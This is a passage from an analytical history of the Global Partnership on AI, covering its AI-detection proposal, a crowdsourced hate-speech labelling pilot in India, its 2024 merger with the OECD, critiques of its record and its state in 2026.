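Legislators had many other reasons to act. ChatGPT's popularity took them by surprise in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). China had already required companies to mark AI-generated content, and the Future of Life Institute's widely reported open letter had called for watermarking. The claims that the proposal influenced legislators come from the team itself, GPAI and the OECD, and no known statement from a legislator confirms them. The proposal may well have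 helped, but it was probably one of many influences.

Bengio and Russell testified alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic at a US Senate hearing on AI in 2023. Much of the discussion was about identifying AI-generated content. President Biden's executive order that October asked officials to review methods of labelling and detecting such content and to issue guidance. It put no legal duty on companies, as Knott and colleagues acknowledged.

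The EU took until 2026 to explain in practical terms what Article 50(2) required. Under the Act's original timetable, the duty was to apply from 2 August that year. *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"*, published on Verfassungsblog on 8 July 2026, described the EU's new Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content as the first concrete version of the duty and judged that the code gave sensible answers to several open questions.

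### Asking the public about hate speech in India

Social media companies also use AI classifiers to find harmful posts. They train these classifiers on examples that their own staff or contractors have labelled, and outsiders know little about the examples or the labels. Each company therefore has its own definition of hate speech, much of it hidden in its training data.

Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, tested an alternative as part of Knott and Pedreschi's project. All the platforms in a region would share one training set, and a representative sample of the public would label it, in effect voting on every post in an opinion poll. The researchers ran the pilot in India, where political hate speech often leads to violence, using tweets and memes from the periods before national and state elections.

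Annotators chose what a platform should do with each tweet: remove it, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or show it to more people. They did not have to decide whether it met a definition of hate speech, but each choice made them weigh free speech against possible harm. In a second study, annotators compared pairs of tweets and chose the more hateful one. A third study applied the original four choices to memes.

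The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the paired judgements into a scale. The model gives each tweet a score, and the chance that annotators will consider one tweet more hateful than another is the first tweet's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If one tweet's score is three times another's, annotators should choose it as the more hateful three times out of four. A platform could use the scores to decide how far to reduce a tweet's reach.

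The researchers trained three language models, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, to classify text, first on HASOC, an existing collection of labelled hate speech, and then on the annotators' four-way choices. A classifier can also learn how annotators' answers to a post were split, rather than only which answer was most popular. Chakraborti and colleagues suggested that platforms could be more lenient where people disagreed, so that political debates could continue.

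That suggestion could work badly for minorities. Suppose a post attacks a small religious group, whose members want it removed, while most other annotators see nothing wrong with it. The group's objections would count as disagreement, which under this rule is a reason for leniency. Platforms would still have to remove whatever the law prohibits, but the law does not cover decisions about how widely to show a post.

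The pilot was too small to settle such questions. Its few annotators could not represent the Indian public, so the democratic part of the idea remained largely untested. Chakraborti and colleagues were mainly developing the software and methods for a much larger study. *Towards a crowdsourced framework for online hate speech moderation*, a conference paper about the first stage, described plans to add memes and posts that mix English with Hindi or Bengali. The team added the memes in 2024.

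### What came of the 2024 plan

The 2024 work plan contained 25 projects, 13 continuing and 12 new. The basic budget, which Canada and France provided, did not cover the new ones, so GPAI invited member governments to adopt them.

The Responsible AI and Data Governance groups delivered what they had planned. They had eight projects between them, including a joint one, and all eight had published something by November 2024:

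| Project | Status in the plan | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public registers of government algorithms (joint) | New | Survey, case studies and recommendations |
| Digital ecosystems that empower communities | New | Case studies intended to guide the design of such systems |
| Social media governance | Continuing | Report on the Indian pilot; policy brief on EU platform rules |
| Responsible AI strategy for the environment | Continuing | Report on readiness to use AI for net zero |
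| Gender equality and diversity | Continuing | Policy recommendations and a guide to implementing them |
| Scaling responsible AI solutions | Continuing | Report on building an international community of practice |
| Co-generated data | Continuing | Reports and principles on copyright and data protection in generative AI |
| Government as a provider of data | Continuing | Full report, practical tool and checklist |

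The project on algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that government bodies use, went from a proposal to recommendations within about a year. In May 2024 the experts published a survey of ways governments can make their algorithms more transparent. By November they had added case studies of registers in Chile, the EU and the UK, and recommendations for governments. This was a sensible topic for GPAI because its own members could act on the advice, but the OECD names none that did.

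The data-sharing project also moved towards practical use. In 2023 its experts studied how governments in the UK, Taiwan, Nigeria and Colombia shared data for AI, and a year later they produced a checklist for officials, according to the OECD.

It is less clear how many of the other two groups' projects produced results by November 2024. The Future of Work group had six projects, including ones on AI literacy for factory workers and the effects of generative AI on South American labour markets. The Innovation and Commercialization group had four, and the two groups shared another on designing AI systems. The plan's list of 25 projects is also incomplete, since it omits the Future of Work project that produced GPAI's *Annual Report AI for Informal Sector Workers* (2025).

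The five ideas from the Montreal workshop depended most on governments. If a member adopted one, GPAI would approve it through a faster procedure and issue an open call for experts. None of the five appears in the OECD's lists of projects for the Responsible AI and Data Governance groups, and it is unclear whether any government adopted one.

The remaining project, Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), had grown out of the town hall and was the first to involve all four groups. Its experts were to cover aspects of generative AI that the individual groups had missed, answer questions from member governments, and work with companies and start-ups. SAFE published its first report, a survey of AI safety risks and possible solutions, in March 2025, more than two years after the United States asked for a quick analysis. A second report, on the trustworthiness of models and the governance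 of their data, followed in June. By then, GPAI had merged with the OECD's AI work, and the OECD lists both reports with a notice that member governments had not approved them.

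## The 2024 merger with the OECD, the judgements on GPAI, and the fate of the groups

The OECD's agreement with Canada and France to host GPAI's Secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a replacement but could not agree on one. GPAI's concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024) records this failure but not what they disagreed about. The members extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to agree on a permanent one.

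Eighteen members joined a small working group on GPAI's future, which met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March the group offered the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the partnership the same day. Moving out would have meant finding a new host in less than four months, which probably made the decision easier. The partnership would also follow the OECD's financial rules, so members no longer needed the kind of agreement they had just failed to negotiate.

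One member asked for clearer wording in the merger text on control of the budget and on the "equal footing" of all members. GPAI did not name the member, but countries outside the OECD had the most reason to ask. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment. The hosting arrangement ran out two days later.

Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3–4 July. In their declaration, published by GPAI (2024), they recalled their promise at the previous summit, seven months earlier, to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". Shortly before the meeting, the Indian news site Firstpost reported that India wanted GPAI to become the leading authority on AI, including its regulation, and that the United States, France and other major members had agreed. Ministers gave GPAI no such role in the declaration. GPAI kept its name and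 gained members, but no longer had its own Secretariat.

### A critic from the OECD and a critic from the experts

Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the September 2024 Brookings article on GPAI's lessons, was hardly a neutral observer. His CV, published by Brookings (2023), shows that he directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation from July 2009 to July 2023. According to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*, he also oversaw the creation of the OECD's working party on AI. His article compared GPAI unfavourably with the OECD's AI programme, which he had helped to build. He was also a senior official at the OECD, GPAI's host, during the partnership's first three years, and would have known its money and staffing problems well.

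Wyckoff argued that other members felt the two founders were in control because the Montreal and Paris centres organised all the substantive work. Institutions in other countries, and even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute. Unreliable funding led to frequent staff changes and the loss of GPAI's early momentum. He estimated that a new international body on AI needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. By 2024 GPAI's members were contributing EUR 54,000 each to the Secretariat, or about EUR 1.6 million if all 29 paid. The centres had their own budgets, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

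Wyckoff thought the confusion about GPAI's purpose did the most damage. Many experts joined believing they would help make international policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that governments would make policy elsewhere, at the OECD or the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying out that policy. He blamed this confusion for the experts' frustration and for "a dearth of useful outputs". In his view, GPAI's clearest success was diplomatic, because it nearly doubled its membership in four years and brought in countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

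The remark about outputs is the weakest part of the article, since Wyckoff discusses no GPAI projects. The groups published dozens of reports, and at least one project may have helped people directly. Experts applied the Future of Work group's fair-work principles to Sama, a data-labelling firm in Kenya and Uganda. The OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* credits this with significant improvements in pay, contracts and working conditions, although that is the project's own finding. Wyckoff's claim is stronger if "useful" means useful to governments, because there are few known examples of a government acting on a GPAI report.

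Germany nominated Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, to GPAI's first cohort of experts. In 2023, she and Backovsky wrote in *Going Nuclear?* that GPAI's first three years had been deeply frustrating for many experts, though some had thrived and produced "some excellent work".

Most organisations, they explained, bring in experts to debate a question for a day or two, then write the policy themselves because they know what is politically possible. GPAI left its experts to choose their own problems and work on them in their spare time, with little contact with the governments that had nominated them. The Steering Committee selected projects without explaining its choices, and a few people received a disproportionate share of the limited resources. At the first two summits the experts were "overqualified passive members of an audience". Japan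 improved matters at the 2022 meeting in Tokyo, but government delegates spent much of it trying unsuccessfully to persuade one member to let another country join.

Backovsky and Bryson also objected to how the Steering Committee read GPAI's rules, which ruled out "developing high-level AI norms or policy" at the Trump administration's insistence. The experts had understood this to mean that GPAI could not make binding rules, but Backovsky and Bryson said the committee treated AI governance in general as off limits, even for study. The committee can't have enforced that very strictly, since the experts made climate recommendations to governments and Knott and Pedreschi's team proposed a law on AI detectors.

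Backovsky and Bryson had different loyalties from Wyckoff, which gives some weight to their agreement that GPAI's mission was unclear and its experts had no real part in policymaking. They wanted opposite remedies. Backovsky and Bryson saw the OECD as one of several competing bodies that together made AI governance "deeply dysfunctional". They called for a central agency with technical and political capacity, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, either by strengthening GPAI or by creating something new. Wyckoff believed that a loose network of existing organisations would move faster and be harder for any one interest to capture. He advised the UN, which was considering new AI bodies, to use an existing organisation if it could. The merger was much closer to his position.

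### The experts' own account

The experts had described much the same problem in a joint report published by GPAI in 2022. Their main request was a closer relationship with governments. They asked members to adopt projects from the 2023 work plan, either by joining a project's steering group or by helping to put its results into practice. Joanna Shields, who was about to hand over to Inma Martinez as their chair, wrote that GPAI needed to trust the experts and "let their knowledge and expertise guide us".

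The report's 12 recommendations may not have helped, because many were only for governments to "consider" something. One was to consider the merits of "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", which a minister could accept without taking any action.

A year later, Martinez wrote in GPAI's annual report that some of the experts' solutions had been presented to the US Congress and the European Commission and "incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives". She did not say which solutions or which orders. The proposal for AI detectors is the most likely candidate, but there is little evidence that it changed European or American rules.

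Martinez also said the experts had been able to respond to ChatGPT only because she happened to have a direct relationship with one of the member governments. She wanted a proper procedure for bringing new developments to members' attention. Three years after GPAI's launch, contact between experts and governments still depended partly on personal connections, much as Bryson had complained.

### New rules for experts and their reports

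The merger combined the MEG with ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts. Under GPAI's concept note, member governments nominate people to the joint expert community and the Secretariat can invite others. Experts no longer serve fixed terms. The note does not mention self-nomination, which Backovsky and Bryson had disliked because self-nominated experts had no government mandate.

The process for producing publications changed more. Previously, the experts leading a project approved its final text. Now the Secretariat drafts an outline with the experts, collects comments from governments and writes the full document. It can publish the document under GPAI's name only after the Plenary, where every member government has a seat, approves it by consensus. The three support centres and the co-chairs of the expert groups can speak in the Plenary but have no part in its decisions.

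This is fairly close to what Backovsky and Bryson had recommended, which was for the organisation to take ownership of what its experts produce. A GPAI report now represents more than its authors' personal opinions, but any one government can delay it, and the experts no longer control the text.

Approval can also be slow. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a guide for policymakers, began in the OECD's working party on AI, which discussed an outline in November 2023 and a first draft in June 2024. The merged GPAI discussed it that December and approved it on 25 June 2025, and the OECD published it in August. Approval took a year from the first draft, although part of that year came before the merger.

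Experts can still publish without the Plenary's approval, but under a separate label. The concept note called it an "affiliated" brand, and the centres now use the name "GPAI Associated Project". Member governments have three weeks to comment on a proposal. The partnership's budget does not fund these projects, so the centres rely on national funding and whatever else they can raise. In *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop*, the OECD presents the division as a strength, with consensus work on policy under one label and experiments under the other. The division only partly answers Wyckoff's complaint about the centres, because Canada, France and Japan still pay for the institutes that run the experiments.

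The Secretariat's funding is more secure. It now comes mainly from the core budget for the OECD's AI work, to which all OECD countries contribute. Members outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 a year instead of EUR 54,000. There were six at the merger (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), so their fees would total only about EUR 120,000 a year.

### Ten groups on paper

The partnership inherited four groups from GPAI and six from ONE AI. The ONE AI groups dealt with AI risk and accountability, AI incidents, AI futures, data and privacy, computing and climate, and an index for measuring AI. All ten were to resume meeting in September 2024 while the Secretariat looked for gaps and duplication.

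At least one of the OECD's groups carried on much as before. The group on AI futures met in November 2024, straight after the Plenary, and invited GPAI delegates and experts to join in, according to the meeting summary in OECD (2025). A year later the OECD's website still listed the subjects of all ten groups, along with newer headings such as health, though this is weak evidence that the groups still met. The pages for GPAI's four groups suggest that they had stopped taking on new work.

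| Group | Latest reports in the OECD's lists | Related work at the centres in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | November 2024 | Mentoring for teams that want to expand responsible AI systems |
| Data Governance | November 2024, then the SAFE reports of March and June 2025 | Workshops for governments on sharing their data |
| Future of Work | December 2024, with some further reports in 2025 | Student projects; a network of research labs on AI and work |
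| Innovation and Commercialization | April 2024 | No direct successor, though a project on data sharing overlaps with its work |

The Innovation and Commercialization group seems to have faded before the merger. The OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* lists the four projects from the 2023 work plan as current and includes no results from the 2024 plan. Its newest item is a report on a meeting about farming that the Indian government held in April 2024.

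The Future of Work group lasted longer. It published four reports in December 2024, including one on generative AI and jobs in Latin America and another round of Fairwork ratings. Its web page has since become a joint page, the OECD's *The Future of Work*, which mostly covers the OECD's own research on skills and employment. The OECD describes the Responsible AI group's last projects as work "under the previous governance of GPAI". It is unclear whether anybody formally closed the groups.

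The OECD keeps the groups' reports in archives, under a notice that experts planned them before the merger, that members did not approve them and that they do not reflect members' positions. The experts' reports had always carried similar notices, so this one does not in itself demote them. But GPAI now also publishes documents that governments have approved, and anyone looking for its official view will turn to those instead.

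### What the centres kept going

Much of the groups' surviving work is at the three centres. Their 2026 plan has nine associated projects, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. The mentoring programme comes from the Responsible AI group, and the work on government data appears to continue a Data Governance project. The student programme began in the Future of Work group in 2021 and now operates on three continents.

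The centres are also studying why organisations that hold data do not share it with AI developers, in a project called VIADUCT (Virtuous Innovative Approaches and Data Use Collaboration for AI Training). The project brings the two sides together to look for arrangements that are lawful, that both can trust and that give data holders a reason to take part. It draws on law, economics and technology, and is meant to produce reports based on real cases. The Innovation and Commercialization group had worked on part of this problem in its study of standard contracts for sharing data, but the OECD does not say whether that study led to VIADUCT.

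New ideas come mainly from the yearly innovation workshop that began in Montreal in 2023. The Tokyo centre hosted the third workshop on 28 and 29 May 2025, with more than 170 participants, according to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025). The participants worked on AI in developing countries, open-source AI, the compatibility of different countries' AI rules, and AI for more languages and cultures.

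Two associated projects followed in 2026. One will create datasets and models for languages and cultures that AI serves poorly. The other, "Living labs for impact", is an online collection of good practice with a name similar to that of the Future of Work group's "AI living lab". This is a better record than that of the first workshop, whose five chosen ideas depended on governments to adopt them.

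The fourth workshop took place in Brazil on 19 and 20 May 2026, with CEIMIA as lead organiser. It drew 75 people from more than fifteen countries, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The Tokyo workshop drew more than twice as many people. Topics in Brazil included data sovereignty and public understanding of AI, which CEIMIA said matched Canadian priorities. CEIMIA also said it intended to align its future work with Canada's national AI strategy. This is natural because Canada funds the institute, but it means one country's priorities can still shape work done in GPAI's name.

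### The partnership in 2026

The merger took GPAI from 29 members to 44 countries because every OECD country joined automatically (OECD, 2024). Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since, bringing the total to 46 countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. New members must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and show that they actively promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that the existing members apply the human rights condition loosely.

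Ministers welcomed the two countries in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and praised "the success of the integrated partnership", according to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026). They were judging their own decision and offered little evidence beyond the interest of new members. Their priorities included tracking national AI policies, collecting data on computing power and investment, analysing AI agents, and improving the system for reporting companies' use of the G7's voluntary code of conduct. Several of these build on the OECD's existing databases and tools. Agriculture is the subject they named that is most closely associated with the old working groups. The centres gave an update on their pilots and youth programmes.

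The OECD says the expert community has over 500 people, but its page about the centres lists more than 240 experts from 44 countries. The lower figure may be out of date, since there were 44 members at the time of the merger. If the higher figure is right, the roughly 150 experts in GPAI's four groups in 2023 would make up less than a third of today's community, even if all of them had stayed.
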